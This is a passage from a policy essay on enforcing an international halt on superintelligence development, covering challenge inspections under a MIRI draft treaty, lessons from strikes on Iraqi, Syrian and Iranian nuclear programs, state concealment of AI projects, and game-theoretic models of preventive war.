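Suppose L is 100 and k is 20. If the state expects a 90 percent chance of attack after refusing and a 10 percent chance after complying, the left side is 80 and it admits the inspectors. If it thinks the chance of attack after complying is 80 percent, the left side is 10 and it refuses. Making an attack after refusal certain would raise the left side to 20, which would leave the state indifferent. Keeping the chance of attack after refusal at 90 percent but reducing the chance after compliance from 80 to 50 percent would raise it to 40, enough for the state to comply. Sending more troops might make the state less willing to comply, if it took them as a sign that an attack was coming anyway.

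Iraq fits this model only roughly, because it cooperated in early 2003 even though it had good reason to expect an invasion. Saddam may have hoped that cooperation would divide the Security Council, as it had in the past, or that the Americans would settle for another bombing campaign. But other governments saw that Iraq was invaded anyway, so a leader who later gave inspectors the same access would have to explain to his generals why he expected a better result.

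Inspections can also make an attack easier, because inspectors learn where things are, who works there and how to get in. In 1996 UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding equipment. Ekeus wrote in Carnegie's collection that some supporting governments made clumsy attempts to use such arrangements for other purposes. In the same collection, Joseph Cirincione thought UNSCOM lost the Council's support partly because of its reported role in espionage. Iraq's complaint about spies was partly true, although Iraq lied about many things.

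For data centers, the side threatening force would have to promise specifically not to attack a site while inspectors had access to it, not to use what it learned for anything else, and not to add new demands after the state complied. Someone else would have to judge whether the state had complied, because otherwise the side making the promise could abandon it whenever it lost patience. A government could then open a suspicious building knowing what it would get in return. The MIRI draft contains parts of this assurance, but its rules on inspections leave a serious gap.

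### Inspections under the MIRI draft

Article X allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of sites suspected of a violation. If Japan asked for one in Brazil, the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. Brazil would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from a party could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both Brazil and Japan would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

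The 24-hour limit would work well for finding chips but badly for finding models. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills about 1,250 servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms, and nobody could get them past a guarded gate unnoticed. But the owner could send a terabyte of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 15 minutes and then erase the copy on site. Iraq, by comparison, needed hours to burn its papers. Inspectors would therefore find a secret data center but might never learn what its owner had trained there.

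Twenty inspections a year should be enough while the list of suspects is short. The earlier example, with 200 sites, produced about six alarms, but 2,000 sites with the same error rate would produce about 42. If all 42 alarms were in one country, 20 inspections chosen at random would miss a given violator on the list more than half the time. A cheat could also use up the quota by making harmless buildings look suspicious. But the limit protects the host from harassment, so it is one of the draft's assurances.

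Iraq twice stopped inspections by objecting to the nationality of the staff. Agreed lists of inspectors would prevent that argument, though a state could still delay by rejecting everyone proposed. The draft tries to avoid this by having its technical body keep lists of inspectors approved in advance.

It protects secrets less well. Inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. That might reassure those two countries, but Brazil would know that anything inspectors reported about its building would reach the two governments most able to bomb it.

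The largest gap is that the consensus rule lets the United States and China veto inspections of their own sites. Suppose American analysts suspect an undeclared building in western China, and China votes against an inspection. China has to open the site only if the Council calls for an inspection, so it has broken no rule and has not visibly turned inspectors away. The United States knows only that China voted no, and China might do that to protect a missile laboratory.

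China could block an inspection, the less drastic and reversible way to test American suspicions, but under Article XII the United States could still strike the building on its own judgment. Under coercive inspection, by contrast, a strike comes only after a state has refused to let inspectors in.

Even for other countries, the draft only loosely connects refusing inspections to the use of force. Article XII lists the articles whose violation can justify protective action, and Article X is not among them. If Brazil locked out an approved inspection team, the Council could find that it had broken the agreement and recommend force. Japan could cite the refusal as evidence of a hidden project. But the draft does not plainly state that refusing inspectors may bring an attack and that admitting them will prevent one.

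Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China rely instead on their own verification efforts and on inspectors with continuing access to declared data centers. These methods would cover most known chips, but neither country would have a right to enter an undeclared site on the other's territory. The two might still approve each other's requests to inspect such sites, since China would want access to American sites as well. This arrangement could work for years and then fail in the first serious crisis, when one side had something to hide or thought the other was using inspections to look for military targets.

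The draft bases its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the rule that inspections go ahead by default. Under the convention, an inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Adopting that rule would remove the veto, but it would not guarantee that governments used inspections. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation, and a mistaken one would embarrass the accuser, though much less than a mistaken military strike would.

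A halt could borrow the convention's rule and connect it to Article XII. A state would have to request an inspection before it could attack, unless a training run was days from finishing. If the host refused, other parties could cut off its chip supplies and demand that it shut down its declared clusters before anyone considered force. If inspectors found nothing, they could leave cameras and power meters, and the site would be protected from attack as long as those kept working. The draft does not include this protection, so a party could still claim new "credible evidence" about a building that inspectors had cleared the week before, although the claim would be harder to defend.

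## Whether force drives programs underground

Critics argue that threatening force would mostly lead states to hide their AI programs. A government that can lose a facility to a missile even after opening it to inspectors has a reason to hide the next one. Critics think a state that wanted superintelligence would still pursue it, but at deeper or more scattered sites, and other governments would know less about the project than if they had made no threats.

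The objection combines three effects that don't always occur together. Delay is the time a program loses because an attack destroys equipment or forces it to use slower methods. Concealment is hiding the work. Resolve is how badly the leaders want the result, and an attack can weaken or strengthen it. A raid might delay a program by five years but leave it larger, hidden and run by angrier people. Whether that counts as a success depends on what everyone else does during the delay.

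The evidence comes from nuclear programs, since no government has yet tried to stop an AI project by bombing it. Most of it concerns actual strikes, because the effect of a threat alone is much harder to trace.

### Osirak, 1981

In the late 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France and began building it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The reactor was subject to international inspection. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and on June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it before it started operating.

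The raid became the standard example of a preventive strike that worked. Amos Yadlin, who flew in it and later led Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2012 that Iraq's nuclear program never fully resumed.

By contrast, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which used new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the raid and started one because of it. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraqi scientists wanted Osirak to give them experience they would need if Iraq later obtained a bigger reactor that inspectors did not monitor. Iraq did not intend Osirak itself to produce plutonium for weapons. It was keeping the option of a bomb open but had not yet decided to build one.

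After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The new program enriched uranium in secret instead of relying on a French reactor. By 1991, Braut-Hegghammer writes, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

She does think the raid caused some delay, because enriching uranium was a slower and harder route to a bomb and the Iraqis were inefficient at it. The Iraq Survey Group's final report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), also concludes that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into a more clandestine program. So the raid had all three effects. But the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in a 2004 policy brief, summarized by the blog Duck of Minerva, that the raid did not substantially slow Iraq and may have sped it up.

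No one can know whether the raid caused Iraq's weapons program. Iraq was already at war with Iran, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, so he might have started the program anyway. The evidence on concealment is stronger. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that when the United States and its allies bombed Iraq in 1991, they had limited success against its nuclear plants because they did not know which plants existed or where they were. The secrecy that followed the first attack protected the program from the second, and it took inspectors on the ground to uncover the rest of it.

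### Syria, 2007

Syria hid its reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, from the start. It built the plant with North Korean help while remaining a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in otherwise good standing. The political scientist Vipin Narang opens *Seeking the Bomb* with the case because the scheme was so brazen. Israel destroyed the reactor in September 2007. Syria denied that the reactor had existed and constructed a new building there, where inspectors found traces of uranium in 2008. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace the reactor.

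The military historian Eliot Cohen had thought raids of this kind were finished. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* quotes his view that secrecy and dispersion would make future attacks far more uncertain than the 1981 strike on a single, visible reactor. Syria hid its reactor but did not disperse its program, so Israel needed only one night of bombing once it found the building. Disguising a reactor is much cheaper than building a second one, so a poor state may be able to hide a program but not disperse it.

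Israel's silence may also have helped. It did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, so Syria's president could pretend that he had lost nothing worth avenging. The MIRI draft requires an attacker to make a public statement, which would rule out such silence and make it harder for the target's leaders to quietly give up. Syria's civil war began less than four years after the raid, so the quiet that followed is weak evidence that a strike can end a program for good.

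### Iran before the 2025 strikes

Iran's nuclear program suggests that the threat of an attack can be enough to drive work underground. In 2009 Iran revealed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, which it had been building secretly inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA that it wanted enrichment to continue if someone bombed its main plant at Natanz. The explanation was convenient, since a secret plant would also have been useful for making a bomb. But Israel and the United States had both talked openly about an attack, so the fear was reasonable, and it would explain why Iran built the plant inside a mountain.

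Sabotage had a milder effect. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines in late 2009 and early 2010 but soon replaced them. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to a couple of years. Inspectors kept their access to Natanz throughout, so other governments lost very little of their knowledge of the program.

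A later attack had a worse outcome. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and close to the 90 percent that weapons usually require. The sabotage was only part of the reason, because the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal three years earlier. Iran had also already begun restricting inspectors. In February 2021 it stopped applying an agreement that gave them wider access, and it barred them from its centrifuge workshops. Some of the secrecy that people now blame on the 2025 strikes therefore began before them.

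### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors still knew a great deal about Iran's uranium just before the attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. That would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. On June 12 Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

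Over 12 days, Israel and the United States damaged seven Iranian facilities that had contained nuclear material. This delayed enrichment, and Iranian officials say the damage has stopped it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the association thinks Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived, and Dawn reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it is intact.

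Inspections then collapsed in stages. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. On November 20 the IAEA's board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. Newsday reported in February 2026 that inspectors had visited every undamaged site at least once, except a power plant under construction. They never got into the bombed sites.

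On February 2, 2026, Iran wrote that past attacks and "the continuation of threats" made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The claim was self-serving, and the IAEA replied that Iran had no right to suspend its obligations. But the claim also fits the previous section's argument that a state that expects to be attacked anyway has little to gain from admitting inspectors.

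Four days later the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored much of its most enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been moving the uranium, clearing rubble or blocking the entrance against another raid. Inspectors might have found out which within hours, but Iran would not let them in.

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28. After three months of war, the IAEA reported in June that it had visited only the Bushehr power plant. It could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or how many centrifuges remained. Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026) noted that the agency's assessment had barely changed, although the war's stated aim was to keep Iran from building a bomb. But with almost no access, the agency would have trouble detecting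 a change in either direction.

By November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it inside the tunnel complex. By then the IAEA was asking only for "incremental steps" toward access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

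Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members leave on three months' notice. In October, UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* relayed an Al Jazeera report on lawmakers' plans for Iran to leave, but noted that Iran's official policy against building nuclear weapons had not changed. In November, the chairman of parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Vesti Kavkaza also reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had made no such decision.

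The strikes clearly caused delay and concealment, but their effect on Iran's resolve is still unknown. Supporters can fairly say that Iran has no bomb and, by its own account, no working enrichment plant. But Iraq took a decade to approach a bomb after the strike on Osirak, and less than 18 months have passed since the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Those strikes did the most damage to large, fixed plants that other governments could already see. They apparently did much less damage to the uranium, which those governments can no longer find. Copies of an AI model's weights would be similarly hard to find after a raid on a data center.

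### What sixteen attacks show about delay

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether the attacks delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They counted attacks that states carried out to slow a weapons program, and compared peacetime and wartime raids. The wartime cases include Allied attacks in the Second World War, Iraqi raids on Iran in the 1980s and the bombing of Iraq in 1991.

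One study found that peacetime strikes delayed nuclear programs, but only modestly. Wartime strikes were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. These findings don't support the view that force always fails or the view that it reliably works. But the peacetime result rests on just two cases, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the record may make force look more effective than it would be against a target they had to attack.

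Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these lessons to Iran in 2012, warning that its sites were spread out, that some might be unknown, and that it had the skilled people to rebuild without much foreign help. In 2025 dispersal did not protect the plants that Israel and the United States knew about. The warning about unknown sites has proved more accurate, since the IAEA cannot locate one of Iran's four enrichment plants.

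The study's most awkward finding for a halt is that the strikes that succeeded came long before the target was close to a bomb. International law gives the attacker the weakest case at that stage. The MIRI draft tries to address this by having parties agree in advance that a cluster of chips can justify force, which might make an early strike on a state that signed more acceptable. But a non-party would not have agreed to this, so a strike on it would look much like Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq, which the UN Security Council unanimously condemned.

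Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief hypothesizes that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. Attacks on a state that is partway there have mixed results, because the loss is expensive but the leaders now want a weapon to prevent the next attack. A state that has mastered the whole process may speed up, because it can rebuild fastest and has powerful people with careers invested in the program.

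If the same pattern holds for AI, a strike would be most effective against a country with one imported cluster and a few dozen experts. It would be least effective against the United States or China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, because they have the most experience and could recover soonest.

### Why an AI project is hard to hide

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. A centrifuge plant that could make enough material for a bomb each year may need less than a megawatt, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. A government therefore could not evade a halt simply by building a site like Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, and filling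 it with chips.

A strike on chips could have longer-lasting effects than the 1981 strike on Iraq because the chips could be harder to replace. After 1981, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program again, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count such lost suppliers among the indirect benefits of an attack. Iraq could still buy equipment elsewhere. In a working halt, every important chip supplier would refuse to sell, and a state that lost 100,000 chips might have no way to replace them. Iran can replace its losses more easily because it makes its own centrifuges.

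A hidden project would also need people. Saddam could assign ten times as many scientists to a secret program because few outsiders were watching them, but the few hundred people who may be critical to frontier AI work would be much easier to track. Training new experts in secret would take time, and they would have less to learn from because the halt would ban research.

### What could make hiding easier

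None of these obstacles is permanent. The word "easily" matters in Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about underground data centers, because a rich government that feared an attack could spend heavily to harden some sites against bombs or spread its training over several places. It might also start with chips that companies sold before the halt and that nobody has located.

More efficient algorithms would make a secret project easier to hide, since it would need fewer chips, use less power and give off less heat. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait to agree, the more likely it is that hardware will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen. Secret projects would therefore have fewer places to hide if a halt began soon than if it began in ten years, even if the text of the agreement were the same.

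An AI project might also need to stay secret for less time than a nuclear one. Iraq's program ran for about a decade after Osirak, which gave defectors, suppliers and foreign spies many chances to expose it. A state that already had the chips and a working method might need secrecy for only months. Research beforehand could take years, but satellites would detect little of it.

Dispersal would also make a project harder to destroy. If it ran at five sites and an attack on each had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all five would be only 59 percent. Destroying four might delay the project for years, or the fifth might hold the only copy of the weights that mattered. The attacker would first need to find all five sites, and each strike would risk killing bystanders or hitting the wrong building.

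### Whether the cost of hiding is high enough

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend deterrence by sabotage, have a good reply to the objection that force drives programs underground. A state that hardens its AI projects has to spend resources it could have used for research. So even a threat that nobody carries out can slow a determined state, and on this view driving its program underground is part of the threat's purpose.

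Whether the reply works depends on how much hiding slows a project and how much it lowers the chance of being stopped. Suppose an openly run project takes four months, and other governments have a 30 percent chance of stopping it each month. It finishes with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. A hidden version takes four times as long, but the monthly chance of being stopped falls to 5 percent, so it finishes with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent. At these monthly risks, the cheat does better by hiding unless hiding makes the project more than about seven times slower.

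These invented numbers show how hiding could defeat deterrence. In the earlier example, other governments had to stop about 64 percent of violations to make cheating unattractive. They would stop 76 percent of open projects but only 56 percent of hidden ones, so a threat that looked strong enough would not deter a government willing to hide. The threat would work again if a hidden project took a little over 20 months instead of 16, or if the monthly chance of stopping it rose from 5 to 7 percent. Better detection and tighter control of chips could each make the threat strong enough.

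The critics still have to compare this with a halt not backed by force. Under such a halt, a state that could ignore sanctions and train openly might finish its project nearly every time. A threat that drove projects underground but cut their success rate to 44 percent would make a successful violation more likely only if it also more than doubled the number of governments that tried. The Osirak raid suggests that force can prompt new attempts, since it appears to have created a weapons program where there had been none. But Iraq was responding to an actual attack, and a threat to attack only states that violate the halt should provoke fewer governments.

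Threats of force can also make it harder for states to reassure their rivals, an effect that is harder to measure. A government with lawful data centers might bury them because it feared a mistaken strike or an ordinary war, and it might refuse visitors who could pass the location to an enemy. Its rivals would then see a hardened site they could not enter, as they do at Isfahan, and would have to guess whether the government was cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its projects and rejects demands for transparency gives its rivals ample confirmation that it is hostile, but that would be true only if lawful states had no reason to do the same.

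Outsiders might underestimate or overestimate a program that has gone underground. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a strike can give them a false sense of security while the program continues in secret. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, in The American Conservative, recalls that inspectors were surprised after the 1991 war by how far Iraq's program had advanced. In an AI halt, overestimating could be just as harmful. A government that could no longer see its rival's chips might assume they were in use and restart its own program, even if they were idle.

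A treaty could reduce this confusion by banning buried or hardened clusters. Hendrycks and Khoja already urge states to avoid hardening that others could read as a drastic escalation. Under a ban, an innocent government would know what not to build, and an underground cluster would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. But every party would have to leave its most valuable computers where a rival could destroy them, and few governments would accept that unless they trusted the promise not to attack.

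## How the threat could invite an early attack

A government that leaves its chips where others can destroy them has to trust them not to do so while it obeys the halt. If that trust fails, a state may act early. A state that has threatened a strike could launch it too soon because it expects the target to become harder to hit. A state under threat could attack the bombers, ships or satellites it expects others to use against it. And a state that thinks the halt is collapsing could race to finish a superintelligence before anyone can stop it.

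### Striking before the target hardens

Israel timed its 1981 raid on Osirak to come before Iraq loaded the reactor with fuel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel had to act soon or not at all. In early 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, argued similarly about Iran's mountain plant at Fordow, warning that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", with so much of its program underground that an Israeli attack would no longer work. American officials thought there was more time, partly because the United States had heavier bombs. Israel did not attack that year.

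A threat can create this kind of deadline. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several views on how a race for AI could lead to war. One contributor, Karl Mueller, lists hardening and hiding AI facilities among the ways to avert an attack, because an attacker will hold back if it expects to fail. But these defenses protect a site only once they are complete, which gives an attacker a reason to strike before then.

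A strike on a data center also has a deadline, because it achieves little once someone has copied the finished weights. A government unsure of the breakout time would want to strike well before its best estimate, when its evidence would also be weakest.

The American position in 2012 suggests a partial remedy. A government confident that it can still strike next year has less reason to strike today. A ban on buried clusters would therefore make early attacks less likely.

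### Attacking the forces behind the threat

In 1940 President Roosevelt kept the main American Pacific fleet at Pearl Harbor instead of returning it to California, hoping to deter Japan from seizing European colonies in Southeast Asia. Japan attacked the fleet in December 1941 because it was the force most able to interfere with those conquests. By then the United States had also cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run out within about two years. A country outside the halt could face similar pressure from a chip embargo and foreign bombers within range.

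Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The threat of revenge doesn't deter them, because the victim would be dead.

Fearon gives the condition exactly. Let *f* be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *s* its chance if it is attacked first. Let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs of war, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. No peaceful settlement is safe from a surprise attack if

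f − s > a + b.

Suppose a state has a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.4 chance if its rival does. If war would lose each side 0.2 of the value of what they are disputing, a settlement can hold, because their combined losses of 0.4 exceed the 0.3 advantage of attacking first. If each would lose only 0.1, at least one side would do better by attacking, whatever the settlement. Between nuclear powers, the losses would normally be far greater than any advantage from surprise.

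Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone causes many wars. He thinks it mainly makes other disputes harder to settle. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of moving first, he finds no evidence that these views made them think war was inevitable. The political scientist Dan Reiter, writing the same year, found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

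This route is therefore probably the least likely of the three to start a war by itself, but the risk still depends on how states base their forces. Brigades on a suspected state's border, like those in the Carnegie plan for Iraq, would tempt that state to attack first much more than submarines it couldn't find would.

### Fear of a rival's future power

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result without the fighting. Fearon identifies a commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to reach such a deal. A state may have good reason to break its promise later, and nobody can force it to keep its word.

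A shift in power creates this problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its new strength, but once it is stronger, it will be able to demand more. Its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, the rival fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

German leaders had this fear about Russia before 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But Fearon thinks that promise would have been too clearly unenforceable to be worth making. He adds that fear of Russia's rise made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

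In Fearon's model, a rising state's chance of winning a war grows from p₁ to p₂ after one period. The declining state's cost of war is c, and δ is the weight that both states give to each period relative to the one before. The declining state attacks in the first period if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the loss from war equals the value of the whole disputed prize in one period, so c is 1. The right side is then 0.01. If the rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.9, the left side is 0.41 and the declining state attacks. If it will rise only to 0.45, the left side is 0.005 and the state accepts the change.

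Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. European powers once did something similar when they gained territory and let their rivals take some too. A verified halt would apply the same idea to AI, since each state would give up a source of future power in return for its rivals doing the same.

### When the same threat helps and when it harms

A state's incentive to attack early depends heavily on whether the halt is working. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight with its rival, victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and the state loses 0.2 from fighting whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, waiting is worth only 0.1, so the state attacks. If a verified halt keeps the balance between them from changing, waiting is worth 0.5, so the state waits.

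Governments would rarely be sure whether the halt would hold. If h is the chance that it holds, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.4h. Waiting and fighting are worth the same when h is 0.75, so the state attacks if it thinks the chance is lower than that.

Suppose the state puts the chance of compliance at 70 percent. Waiting is then worth 0.38, which is less than fighting is worth, so the state attacks. Now suppose a credible threat deters cheating and raises the chance of compliance to 95 percent, making waiting worth 0.48. The forces behind the threat also improve the state's prospects in a fight from 0.6 to 0.65, making fighting worth 0.45. Waiting is now the better choice, so the threat has prevented a war.

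A few years later, after reports of a secret project, the chance that the halt will hold falls to 80 percent. Waiting is now worth 0.42. A state without the extra forces would keep waiting, because fighting would be worth only 0.40 to it. The state that built them attacks, because they make fighting worth more to it than waiting. The same forces had protected the halt when confidence in it was higher.

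Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt but high in a standoff based on threats of sabotage, or if the United States races to control AI by itself. The low rating is reasonable for a halt that governments expect to last. A collapsing halt would be more like the standoff, except that its members might have spent years preparing to attack data centers.

Whether waiting is worth 0.5 depends on verification. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race for superintelligence could start a war between the United States and China, and that they could avoid it by verifying that neither was running such a project. On this view, a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, so banning it would not disrupt civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They think military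 and civilian AI are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets.

The first view is more convincing as long as a dangerous project needs tens of thousands of chips. If a few hundred were enough, the second view would be closer to the truth, and fewer governments could be confident that the balance was frozen.

### War over programs that may not exist

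Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given, but a state usually chooses whether to build a new weapon. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, there is no preventive war if others can see a weapons program from the start. If the program would shift power enough to justify a war, the threat of war should persuade the state not to begin it. If the shift would be smaller, the state can build the weapon without being attacked.

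Uncertainty changes this result. A state may start a secret program hoping nobody will notice. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without clear evidence, and sometimes the state they attack has no program. Debs and Monteiro used the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their main case. Washington could not be sure that Iraq had stopped seeking nuclear weapons, and thought a war would do little harm compared with the danger of an Iraqi bomb. Scholars still disagree about how much the weapons mattered to the decision, but the theory explains why the failure to find a stockpile before the war did not convince Washington that Iraq had stopped.

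In the illustration above, the state attacks once it thinks the halt has more than a 25 percent chance of failing. If that fear comes entirely from a suspected secret program, a state that attacks on a 26 percent suspicion would be wrong about three times in four.

The theory is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a halt, because it implies that a credible threat can prevent both the project and the war if all sides can see what the others are doing. It is much less encouraging if the work can be done in small clusters or in secret. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't judge each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer.

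A halt would extend that period, perhaps by decades. Good inspections could remove much of the uncertainty, and a race would bring the dangerous technology closer. But her argument still counts against a halt that stopped known projects while leaving governments to guess about hidden ones.

### The dash to finish

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the MIRI draft, acknowledges this danger in an essay on countries outside the agreement. If a state believes it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it, it may "dash for the finish line". Others who find out will probably try to sabotage the project. But if they have their own chips and aren't sure sabotage will work, they may abandon the halt and race too.

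A state that expected an attack would have a strong reason to finish its training run quickly. In the previous section's example, an open project had a 30 percent chance each month of being stopped, so a four-month run finished 24 percent of the time. With twice as many chips, the run would take two months and finish 49 percent of the time. The state would also have a strong reason to skip safety tests that took several weeks. Miles Brundage warns in the RAND collection that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners, and fear of an air raid would add to that pressure.

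A threat strong enough to prevent a dash might be too weak to hold the halt together after one began. In the earlier model of cheating, a state that was sure its rival would cheat was better off complying only if the threat stopped more than 91 percent of violations. If everyone could see a dash, the other states would have no doubt that their rival was cheating. Unless they were almost certain to stop it, each would be better off restarting its own program, even though the race would put them all in greater danger.

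The MIRI team's main answer is the embargo on chips for non-parties. Without replacements, the chips those countries already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. This would reduce the danger over time, but it could make the first few years more dangerous. A government with 50,000 aging chips would know that its chance of success was shrinking every year. Its position would resemble Japan's in 1941, and it would have reason to start soon if it ever meant to race.

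Offering that government access to the supervised chips that parties may use could persuade it to join instead, but the offer would work best before the embargo had done its damage.

The parties' own chips would help deter cheating. A state planning to break the halt would have to consider that the United States and China could restart their clusters and overtake it. But the same chips would make the halt easier to abandon, because each large power would know that the others could restart within days. If all parties had dismantled their clusters, a lone cheater would have a longer lead, but a general race would take much longer to begin. The MIRI draft would keep the chips, which leaves the risk of a sudden race.

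### How leaders' beliefs affect the risk

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, says that fear of a rising rival drove the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell to propose preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how far he went. In the late 1940s, he more consistently argued that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, a threat quite close to the one now proposed for AI. The United States did not follow his advice. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war.

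The danger of preventive attack depends on what leaders expect from AI. In a passage from *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quoted in the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

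*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss the idea of a decisive AI advantage as science fiction. This could make them careless about rogue AI but less likely to start a preventive war. The paper also argues that destroying a rival's AI program might not be feasible, and that a state probably would not go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless.

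A halt would weaken some of these restraints. Governments would probably agree to one only if they no longer thought of superintelligence as science fiction. The agreement would also make work that looks harmless a declared violation and permit force against it. But a halt would give frightened leaders a safer option than attacking. The most dangerous time might therefore be after leaders become frightened but before inspections are good enough to reassure them.

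Fearon himself doubts that AGI would give one state a decisive lead. In the RAND collection, he argues that AGI would not let a state safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defense against them. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep their controls off the internet, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, the value of falling behind is much higher for a nuclear power than the 0.1 used in the illustration. If that value is above 0.4, the state has no reason to attack, even if it is sure the halt will fail.

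Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack. Fearon's argument would also do little to reassure leaders who mainly fear AI escaping human control, because nuclear weapons would not deter such an AI.

### What a leading state could do to reassure its rivals

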